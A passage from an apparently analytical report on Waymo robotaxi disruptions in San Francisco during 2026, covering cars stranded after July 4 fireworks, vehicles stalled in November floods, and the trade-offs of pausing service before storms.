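A different kind of surge had occurred two weeks earlier, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park at the city's northern edge, after the Fourth of July fireworks (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). Information about dark traffic lights could not have prevented this, and remote assistants cannot recharge cars. Fleet managers might have prevented it by keeping cars with little charge away from a scheduled event. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies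 (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

Floods caused the next surge, on 18 November 2026. Water came up through manholes on Oak Street, and a Waymo car stopped in front of it in one of the few lanes still open (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several other Waymo cars caused jams elsewhere, and the company paused its service in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

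Five days later, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 am, before more storms arrived (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping early is the surest way to prevent a surge of requests for remote assistance. It also avoids having to return cars through gridlock to depots without power, as Waymo did in December. However, it leaves people without rides in bad weather. That matters little while the city has plenty of buses and human drivers, but it would matter much more if robotaxis had replaced many of them.
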